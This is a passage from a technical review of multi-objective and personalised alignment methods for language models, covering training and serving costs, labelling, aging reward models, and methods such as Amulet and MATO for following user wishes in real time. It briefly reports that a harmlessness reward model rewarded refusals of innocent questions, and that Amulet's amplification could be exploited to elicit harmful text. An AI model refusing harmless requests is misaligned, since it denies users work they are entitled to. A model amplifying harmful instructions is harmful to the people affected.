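| 3 experts | 28 | 42 GB | 14.4 GB |
| 66 (grid for three objectives) | 612 | 924 GB | 22.9 GB |
| 5 experts | 46 | 70 GB | 14.7 GB |
| 1,001 (grid for five objectives) | 9,280 | 14,000 GB | 148 GB |

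With adapters, 1,001 models would fit on a laptop's disk. The main obstacle is training them, which takes 9,280 GPU hours, or more than a year on one GPU.

Merging doesn't require a full copy for each user either. Placing the experts' thin matrices side by side gives one adapter that reproduces the exact weighted average:

$$\lambda_1B_1A_1+\lambda_2B_2A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}\lambda_1B_1 & \lambda_2B_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}A_1\\A_2\end{pmatrix}$$

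For two experts of rank 64, this adapter has rank 128 and takes up 0.27 GB. Only the coefficients λ differ between users, so a server can store the matrices once. The adapter also avoids the errors caused by averaging *A* and *B* separately.

### What the GPU hours leave out

The totals for MORLHF and Rewarded Soups seem to cover only the preference training, not the 20,000 steps of supervised training that came first. The two methods take the same number of hours per run, and these figures would differ if both totals included that earlier training. RiC's main stage also consists of 20,000 supervised steps, so if its total includes them, the comparison exaggerates how much computing RiC needs relative to the other two.

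Reward models are also missing, because Lee and colleagues used ready-made public ones. Zhou and colleagues used them too for most of the objectives in their question-answering task. On the safety task, their harmlessness scorer also served as one of the finished models, so that model needed no additional training run.

Tuning can take more compute than the final run. Lee and colleagues tried three learning rates for Panacea, which would have taken about 61 GPU hours if each trial were a full run. Some methods also rely on earlier training. MOD, which Shi and colleagues call "training-free", avoids training only once the experts exist. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about HoE.

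### The cost of generating text

Developers train a model once, but every answer it generates takes more compute. Suppose a service with two objectives uses 1,000 GPU hours a month to generate text with merged models. MOD would need about 2,000, because both experts must run for every token. The extra 1,000 hours a month is about ten times the total used by all eleven MORLHF runs in the comparison above. For a busy service, a method that needs more training but only one pass per token can use less compute overall.

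MOD also has to keep all its experts in memory. Shi and colleagues reduce the memory load by using several adapters on one base model or by spreading the experts across machines. Adapters save memory but not computing, because each one changes the results inside the network, so the base model has to run again for each expert. Each expert also needs its own cache of intermediate results for the text so far. For LLaMA-2-7B, the cache takes about 0.5 MB per token, so a 4,000-token conversation needs about 2 GB with one model and 6 GB with three.

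Guiding a large model with a small one adds proportionally less computing. Computing per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so PARM's 7-billion-parameter reward model adds about 11 percent when it guides a 65-billion-parameter model. GenARM adds that much for each objective. If the guided model also has 7 billion parameters, PARM doubles the computing per token.

Best-of-*n* needs no policy training, but generating *n* answers to keep one is very expensive. Zhou and colleagues chose *n* so that the method would move about as far from the reference model as MODPO had. They used the formula

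$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With 64 answers for each prompt, the KL divergence is 3.2, and reaching 10 would take about 60,000. At the weaker of the two KL penalties tested, matching MODPO would have taken an impractical number of answers, so the experiments stopped at 128, the most that was feasible.

### A small set of models for all users

Developers may not need a model for every point on a grid of possible preference weights. PALM, the algorithm behind Kim and colleagues' short menus of presets, can also build a small set of trained models. It trains a model only at grid points where the existing models might not be good enough, then discards any it doesn't need.

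PALM can often show that a model is good enough without training a better one. The highest achievable total is a convex function of the preference weights, so between any two sets of weights it can't exceed the straight line joining its values there. In the first section's table of five models, the best totals at weights of 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8 are both 7.4, from models A and D, so no model can total more than 7.4 at equal weights. A and D total only 5.0 there, so PALM would train a model for equal weights and get B, which totals 6.0. This lowers the limit at 0.65/0.35, halfway between 0.8/0.2 and 0.5/0.5, to 6.7. B totals 6.3 at those weights, which is within 10 percent of the limit, so with a 10 percent tolerance PALM doesn't need to train another model.

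The guarantee is that, for any preference weights *w*, the set contains a model π with

$$J_w(\pi) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{opt}_w - \delta$$

where *J<sub>w</sub>* is the weighted total minus any KL penalty, and opt<sub>w</sub> is its highest possible value. Kim and colleagues proved that the set never needs more than

$$n\left(2+\frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{n-1}$$

models, where μ and α control the tolerances. The proportional loss ε is at most 2μ. The fixed loss δ is at most 3*n*α*R* + 2μ*F*, where *R* is the largest total size of the rewards and *F* is the largest penalty. The proof assumes that training finds the best policy each time, and any training error adds to the loss.

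This limit is too loose for planning. With two objectives, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, it allows 557 models and still permits a proportional loss of 20 percent, plus the fixed loss. But the limit doesn't depend on the number of users, and the sets were far smaller in practice. The table shows the largest set for each task. The shortfall is how far the total for the worst-served preference weights fell below the best available for them.

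| Task | Objectives | Models or settings tried | Kept | Worst shortfall | Worst shortfall, evenly spaced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Safety | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| General assistant | 3 | 14 | 6 | under 0.01% | 1.0% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

The safety and assistant rows are for MOD with different preference weights, so those searches trained no new models. On HelpSteer, Kim and colleagues trained 11 or 12 models, whereas a grid of preference weights in steps of 0.1 would have needed 286. Keeping only two models would have left the worst-served preference weights 17.6 percent short. The four objectives came from a reward model that gives 19 scores, and the sets of models did only moderately worse when the test preferences covered all 19.

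The saving was much smaller for mathematics, where PALM trained 6 to 13 models to keep three. With two objectives, the main benefit is having fewer models to store and check. Human review and safety testing are expensive, and a provider can test five fixed models more thoroughly than an unlimited range of merges.

The shortfalls were measured on samples of 20 to 200 sets of preference weights, so they could be larger at weights that weren't sampled. The percentages also depend on where each reward scale puts its zero. PALM tried more models than it kept, while the evenly spaced sets required only the models they kept. However, PALM also usually did better than a version that ran the same search on an evenly spaced grid and tried a similar number of models.

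### Labels for every objective

Each objective needs its own judgements, unless a program can score it, as with length or the answer to a maths problem. Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 BeaverTails pairs, each labelled separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, for a total of 20,000 labels. At one minute per judgement, the labelling would take about 333 hours and could easily cost more than the computing. A third objective would add 10,000 labels, although raters could judge the same answers again.

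In Personalized Soups, Jang and colleagues used about 60,000 judgements from GPT-4, 10,000 for each of six preferences. They needed no judge for comparisons with neutral and negative answers, because they assumed the ranking. A seventh preference would need about 10,000 more judgements.

Some methods use less data. Fine-Grained RLHF used about 2,850 marked answers, and *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* used 1,800 labels.

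GPT-4's 60,000 judgements would have taken people 1,000 hours at a minute each. But a model trained on an AI judge's labels may learn the judge's preferences instead of the users'. In the tests of Personalized Soups, GPT-4 and the crowdworkers disagreed about which method was best. Collecting more labels from an AI judge that always favours longer answers won't correct that bias. Extra labels do help when mistakes are independent. If three people each judge correctly 80 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time.

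An AI judge may also be unavailable for some objectives. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge the helpfulness of answers to provocative prompts because GPT-4's content policy prevented them from using GPT-4.

### Why fixed data age

Many of these studies use labels collected once, for answers from one model. The BeaverTails answers came from the same version of Alpaca-7B that Zhou and colleagues then trained, so the labels suited the model at first. As training changes the model, its answers become less like the ones that raters saw. In Personalized Soups, the mismatch existed from the start because Jang and colleagues trained Tulu-7B using answers from Tulu-30B.

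Old labels can remain in use for years through the reward models trained on them. In 2026, Lee and colleagues still measured harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models based on GPT-2, from 2019, and trained on the HH-RLHF dataset, from 2022. The harmlessness model was the one that rewarded refusals of innocent questions, while a separate reward model gave those refusals negative scores. The flaw may have been there from the beginning, but more policy training on the same reward model would only reinforce it.

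Users' preferences change, as Jang and colleagues point out. If someone starts to care more about brevity, only their preference weights change, and developers need no new labels. But if people's idea of what is funny or harmful changes, the reward model for that objective becomes outdated for everyone who gives that objective any weight.

Developers can collect new labels on the current model's answers, but they then have to pay for labelling again and retrain any models that depend on the labels. Replacing the helpfulness labels in the two-objective comparison would require one new expert for Rewarded Soups and one new run for MAESTRO, each taking about 9 GPU hours. MORLHF would need to repeat ten of its eleven runs, taking about 93 GPU hours in total, because only the model that gives helpfulness no weight is unaffected. With five objectives, the same change would require retraining 715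 of the 1,001 MORLHF models.

Replacing the base model is more disruptive because it requires retraining every expert and weight-conditioned model. A small reward model that guides decoding can work with the new model if both use the same tokens, but it will still have been trained on raters' judgements of an older model's answers.

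## Can these methods follow a person's preferences in real time?

A user who asks for a change mid-conversation expects to see it in the next answer, whereas developers can wait days for a retrained model. Suppose a programming assistant has two objectives, concision and informativeness, with preference weights of 0.3 and 0.7 for a particular user. After a long answer about sorting a spreadsheet, the user writes, "be brief, but show the code, and stop apologising".

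Of these three wishes, only "be brief" looks like a change in preference weights. The service still needs a number for it, such as 0.8 on concision, which either the user sets with a slider or a language model guesses.

No objective specifically covers the request "Show the code". An informativeness reward model may give code a high score, but it will also give a high score to background that this user no longer wants. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1. The last three columns show each answer's weighted total as the weight on concision rises.

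| Answer | Concision | Informativeness | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a full explanation | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Code with one line of text | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| One sentence, no code | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The user wants the middle answer, which is selected only if the weight on concision is between 0.43 and 0.5. If a service converts "be brief" to a weight of 0.8, its answer will leave out the code.

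A user's request to "stop apologising" requires a new objective. At the scale of the MODPO safety experiment, adding one would take 10,000 comparisons, a reward model and then a training run of perhaps nine GPU hours. A program that counts apologies could replace the comparisons, but the policy would still need training, and the conversation would be over long before the training finished.

### From the wish to the next response

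Even a simple change of preference weights takes some work. While a model generates text, the server keeps a cache of intermediate results for the conversation so far. Changing the model's parameters makes the whole cache out of date, and changing a word in the prompt makes it out of date from that word onward. The table shows what each approach has to do when the weight on concision goes from 0.3 to 0.8.

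| Approach | Change before the next response | Cache |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF, MODPO | Switch to the nearest stored model, or train for hours | Rebuild |
| Rewarded Soups | Average the experts again | Rebuild |
| MOD | Change the multipliers on the experts' predictions | Keep |
| PARM | Adjust the small reward model | Keep the large model's, rebuild the small one's |
| MAESTRO | Rewrite the first line of the prompt | Rebuild |
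| Ordinary instruction | None, because the user's message contains the wish | Keep |

Rebuilding is fairly quick. Processing a 4,000-token conversation with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 56 trillion operations, or roughly 0.4 seconds on an A100 running at half its peak speed. MOD avoids this delay and could change the preference weights mid-sentence.

Merging is harder to combine with batching, in which a server generates text for many users at once. To produce one token, a GPU has to read all the model's parameters from memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model that is 14 GB, which takes an A100 about 7 milliseconds. The arithmetic is much faster than the reading, so the GPU can use the same read to serve 32 users in little more time than it takes to serve one. But if each of those users has a differently merged model, the parameters to read total 448 GB, which is more than the GPU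 can hold.

Low-rank adapters remove most of this problem, because merged models built from the same experts then differ only in their coefficients. The serving software has to support separate coefficients for each user. A prompt-conditioned model such as MAESTRO doesn't need this, because all users share the same parameters and only their prompts differ.

None of these changes stops the apologies. For that, the system needs a way to act on an objective that nobody trained it for.

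### Amulet: amplifying an instruction

*Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives the missing reward from the language model itself. For every token, it runs the model twice, once with the user's instruction in the prompt and once without it. If the instruction makes a token more likely, the method treats that token as serving the preference and raises its probability further. It needs no training, reward model or labelled data.

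Amulet does this in many small rounds. Each round favours tokens that the instruction has made more likely, while two KL penalties limit how far the distribution moves from the prompted model and from the previous round. Zhang and colleagues solved each round exactly, so the computer only has to evaluate a formula. Working through that formula shows that all the rounds together amount to one adjustment:

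$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{plain}}(a)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{pref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{plain}}(a)}\right)^{c}$$

Here *a* is a possible next token, and π<sub>pref</sub> and π<sub>plain</sub> are the model's probabilities with and without the instruction. With *c* = 1 this is ordinary prompting, and a larger *c* amplifies the instruction. The exponent starts at 1 and grows by the rule

$$c_{t+1} = \frac{\eta\alpha\,(c_1 + \dots + c_t) + \eta\lambda t + c_t}{\eta\lambda t + 1}$$

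where η is the step size, α scales the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the prompted model. At the paper's settings (η = 10, α = λ = 2), *c* is about 4.5 after 20 rounds, 5.6 after 60 and 6.1 after 100. This fits the reported results, which improved sharply over the first 20 rounds and changed much less afterwards. It also means that the process never settles, because *c* keeps growing slowly. The paper's proof of convergence assumes a much smaller step size than the experiments used.

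Suppose that without any instruction the assistant would begin its next answer with "Sorry" 40 percent of the time and "Here" 60 percent of the time. Adding "stop apologising" changes this to 25 and 75 percent, which doubles the odds of "Here". Amulet with *c* = 5.6 multiplies the odds by about 49, and "Sorry" drops to around 1 percent. But Amulet would have no effect if the instruction had left the odds unchanged. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model must already respond to the instruction at least a little.

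The tests of Amulet covered four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, four sets of questions and four preferences (creative, verbose, concise and uplifting), for a total of 64 combinations. A reward model for instruction-following gave Amulet the highest score in 75 percent of them. Linear Alignment, an earlier method that makes a single adjustment, came first in 20 percent, and ordinary prompting in 2 percent. On four further preferences, including formal and sycophantic, Amulet scored highest in 58 percent of combinations. The gains were largest with Llama-3.1-8B. For creative answers to one set of questions, this model scored 0.35 without an instruction, 0.36 with one and 0.62 with Amulet.

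Strong amplification can also overshoot. When asked for a verbose answer about avoiding travel scams, the model addressed "peripatetic individuals" and praised the question at length, while by that point the ordinary prompted answer was already advising the reader to research the destination. A reward model may rate such prose more highly for instruction-following than a traveller would.

Amulet took 113 milliseconds per token on a consumer GPU, compared with 21 for prompting. Most of the difference comes from unoptimised code, since a single round took 102 milliseconds and the other 59 rounds added only 11. An efficient version would still need two passes through the model for each token.

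### MATO: separate rewards for several wishes

The user in the example has three preferences. Amulet amplifies them as one instruction, so it also amplifies any existing imbalance in how strongly the model responds to each. If the model responds strongly to "be brief" and weakly to "show the code", Amulet makes the answer much briefer but may not add the code. In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B satisfied all four preferences it was given in 32 percent of its answers with Amulet, compared with 66 percent when the preferences were simply in the prompt.

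MATO gives each wish its own prompt. The reward for a token on wish *k* is

$$\hat r_k(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid \text{prompt with wish } k)}{\pi(a \mid \text{prompt without any wish})}$$

This is DPO's link between reward and policy, with a prompted copy of the model in place of a trained expert. MATO then combines the copies' predictions as MOD combines experts', raising each copy's probabilities to the power of a preference weight and multiplying the results. To keep the text coherent, it also multiplies in the prediction of a copy whose prompt lists all the wishes. Finally, it applies the same kind of amplification as Amulet, but more gently, because the exponent *c* stays just below 2 at MATO's settings.

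MATO also adjusts the preference weights as the answer grows. It keeps a running total of each wish's reward, *R<sub>k</sub>*, and gives more weight to wishes that have fallen behind:

$$w_k \propto w_k^{\text{user}} \exp(-R_k/\tau)$$

The temperature τ, which was 1 in the experiments, controls how strongly the totals affect the weights. Suppose the user's weights are 0.5 on brevity, 0.3 on showing code and 0.2 on not apologising. Partway through the answer, the totals are 1.0, −0.5 and 0.5, because the text is short but contains no code yet. The weights for the next token become 0.23, 0.62 and 0.15, so MATO now mostly favours tokens that lead to code.

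This correction can override what the user asked for. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 differ by a factor of four, but a gap of 1.4 between the running totals cancels out that difference. The totals can also keep growing with the length of the answer, so an early imbalance may affect the weights long afterwards. Luo and colleagues tried an average that gradually discounts earlier tokens, which raised the mean score on 100 requests from 2.76 to 2.88 out of 5. The rewards are also approximate. They ranked all the preferences in the same order as an AI judge's scores about 70 percent of the time, so the correction sometimes favours the wrong preference.

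The main test used 945 requests from Multifaceted, a dataset from the project that produced Janus. Each request came with four preferences, and GPT-4o scored how well each answer met each one. The table shows how often an answer scored at least 3 out of 5 on all four. OPAD is another method that adjusts predictions during generation, but it treats the preferences as one instruction.

| Model | No preferences given | Prompting | OPAD | MATO |
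|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14% | 19% | 25% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21% | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 66% | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 70% | 74% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48% | 78% | 88% | 90% |

MATO came first with every model, but with the two larger Qwen models, OPAD achieved most of the same lead over prompting. The results also depended on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the answers, MATO and prompting tied at 42 percent with Llama-3.1-8B, and MATO led by 51 to 47 percent with Qwen3-8B.

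The benefit was clearer with more preferences, as this comparison of average scores and generation times shows.

| Preferences | Prompting, score | MATO, score | Prompting, seconds per token | MATO, seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.31 | 4.33 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 4.15 | 4.30 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 3.51 | 3.88 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 3.10 | 3.36 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 3.15 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

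Luo and colleagues conclude that prompting may be the better choice for two to four preferences when responses have to be fast. At these speeds, a 200-token answer to the user's three wishes would take about 12 seconds with prompting and 24 with MATO. The MATO times assume that the server runs all the prompted copies in parallel. When the copies ran one after another, MATO took 0.16 seconds per token for two preferences and 0.56 for ten. Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Three wishes need five copies, so a server that could handle 40 prompted users at once could handle only eight with MATO.

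### Spectral Souping: learning from reactions

Amulet and MATO need users to put their wishes into words. Chow and colleagues designed Spectral Souping for users who only react to responses, for example by choosing between two. Developers train a set of experts in advance, and the system learns online how much of each expert to use for a particular person.

For every pair of responses, each expert implies a reward gap, given by how much its training shifted the odds between the two. Write Δ for the list of these gaps and λ for the user's current coefficients. The predicted probability of the choice the user made is σ(λ · Δ), so learning λ is logistic regression. Refitting after every choice would be slow, so Chow and colleagues propose a quick update:

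$$S_{\text{new}}^{-1} = S^{-1} + p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^\top, \qquad \lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + (1-p)\,S_{\text{new}}\,\Delta$$

where *p* is the predicted probability of that choice and *S* measures how uncertain the system still is about λ. Suppose the coefficients for the concision and informativeness experts are both 0.5, *S* is the identity matrix, and the user picks a response with gaps of 2 and −1. The system had given this choice a probability of 62 percent. The coefficients move to 0.85 and 0.33. After a second, identical choice they move only to 0.98 and 0.26, because the choice was less surprising and the system is more certain.

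That growing certainty is a problem if the user's preferences change. Each choice can only add to *S*<sup>−1</sup>, so later choices tend to have less effect, and the system may be slow to adjust when someone who used to like long explanations starts to want short ones. A standard remedy in tracking problems is to discount older evidence, but this makes estimates noisier for people whose tastes are stable.

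Chow and colleagues tested Spectral Souping with Gemma 3 models, using 30 experts for general questions, 32 for image-generator prompts and 15 for sleep coaching. On simulated users whom the experts had not been trained for, Spectral Souping averaged 83, 88 and 72 percent, respectively, of the performance of a model trained with RLHF for each user. It also beat Personalized Soups, even after the researchers tuned that method's merging coefficients.

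The assistant in the example has too few experts for this. When the researchers removed experts at random, performance dropped sharply once there were fewer than seven for general questions, five for images and thirteen for sleep coaching. With only a concision expert and an informativeness expert, no choice of coefficients would reliably stop the apologies, because neither expert was trained to avoid them.

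A large collection of experts also takes a lot of computing to run. In the theory, the experts differ only in the model's output layer, so they could share nearly all of their computing, but the researchers got better representations by putting adapters in every layer. Combining the exact predictions of 30 of these experts takes a separate pass for each one, plus one for the reference model. Merging their parameters avoids the extra passes but brings back the approximations of Rewarded Soups.

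### Telling a capable model what you want

A capable assistant can follow the user's sentence directly as an instruction. A language model can understand that "be brief, but show the code" means short explanations and complete code, which two preference weights could hardly express. It can also stop apologising when asked, without a reward model that scores apologies. Following the instruction needs no additional passes, leaves the cache intact and doesn't interfere with batching.

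Lee and colleagues found prompting much less effective. When they tested MAESTRO on a new pair of objectives, a model given the same prompts but no MAESTRO training covered a range four to five times smaller. This is weak evidence about prompting today, because that model was LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model, with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The test also expressed requests as percentages, which is unnatural.

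Results with newer models suggest that prompting works considerably better on more capable models. In Luo and colleagues' tests, adding the preferences to the prompt raised the share of fully satisfactory answers by 5 percentage points for the smallest Qwen3 model, 27 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 30 for the largest. Wording probably also matters. Llama-3.1-8B gained 32 points from prompting in that study, but prompting had little effect on the same model when Zhang and colleagues told it that its answer "should be creative as much as possible".

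Better prompting doesn't necessarily make the other methods redundant. MATO's lead over prompting was 12 points with the 32-billion-parameter model but only 5 with the 8-billion-parameter one, perhaps because a stronger model's response to each instruction is a better signal to amplify. The largest model in either study was Llama-2-70B, which is far weaker than the leading assistants of late 2026. How much Amulet or MATO would improve those assistants is unknown, and outsiders can't easily test this because both methods need the model's full next-token probabilities.

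Assistants such as ChatGPT also let users save custom instructions and can carry details over from earlier conversations. The service adds this text to the prompt, so the user doesn't have to ask for brevity again. For most people, this kind of memory is a closer alternative to learned preference weights than a single prompt is, because it also adapts to the individual over time.

Saved instructions accumulate, and prompting can work less well as they do. Luo and colleagues' average score for prompting fell from 4.31 with two preferences to 2.97 with ten. Old instructions can also conflict with new ones. If a user saved an instruction to keep answers short and now asks for a full explanation, the model has to judge whether this is an exception or a change of mind. The same problem arises with a stored weight, because someone has to decide whether to overwrite it.

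Long conversations may also be a problem. Lee and colleagues suggest that MAESTRO's lead was widest on BeaverTails because its prompts are longer, so the model has more text to process besides the line stating the preference. However, their inputs were at most 512 tokens, and a recent model trained to handle long conversations may behave differently. The tests of Amulet, MATO and Spectral Souping don't settle the question either, because they all relied on simulated users or automatic judges, not on real people changing their minds partway through a conversation.

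### What explicit weights can still do

Numerical weights are most useful where words are imprecise. Luo and colleagues asked MATO for different mixtures of helpfulness and humour by writing the weights into the prompt. The answers were good, but their scores were unevenly spread, so a small change in the weights did not reliably produce a small change in the mixture. MORLHF, RiC and MOD gave a much smoother range, but their answers were worse overall, and smooth control is of little use if the answers at most settings are poor. When asked for a story about nuclear physics with a weight of 0.7 on humour, the MORLHF model repeated that it was no expert, while MATO wrote about a scientist trying to turn breakfast cereal into energy.

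Preference weights also let a provider control the model from outside the conversation. A company can fix the weight on harmlessness for every user and test the resulting behaviour before release, whereas a user's later messages can counteract an instruction in the prompt. Amulet, by contrast, amplifies any instruction the model responds to, and Zhang and colleagues warn that users could exploit it to get harmful text.

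A practical system could use both. For the request in the example, it might moderately raise the weight on concision and rely on the user's sentence in the prompt for the code and the apologies. If thousands of other users also asked it to stop apologising, the developers would have a reason to collect comparisons and train the model on that objective.
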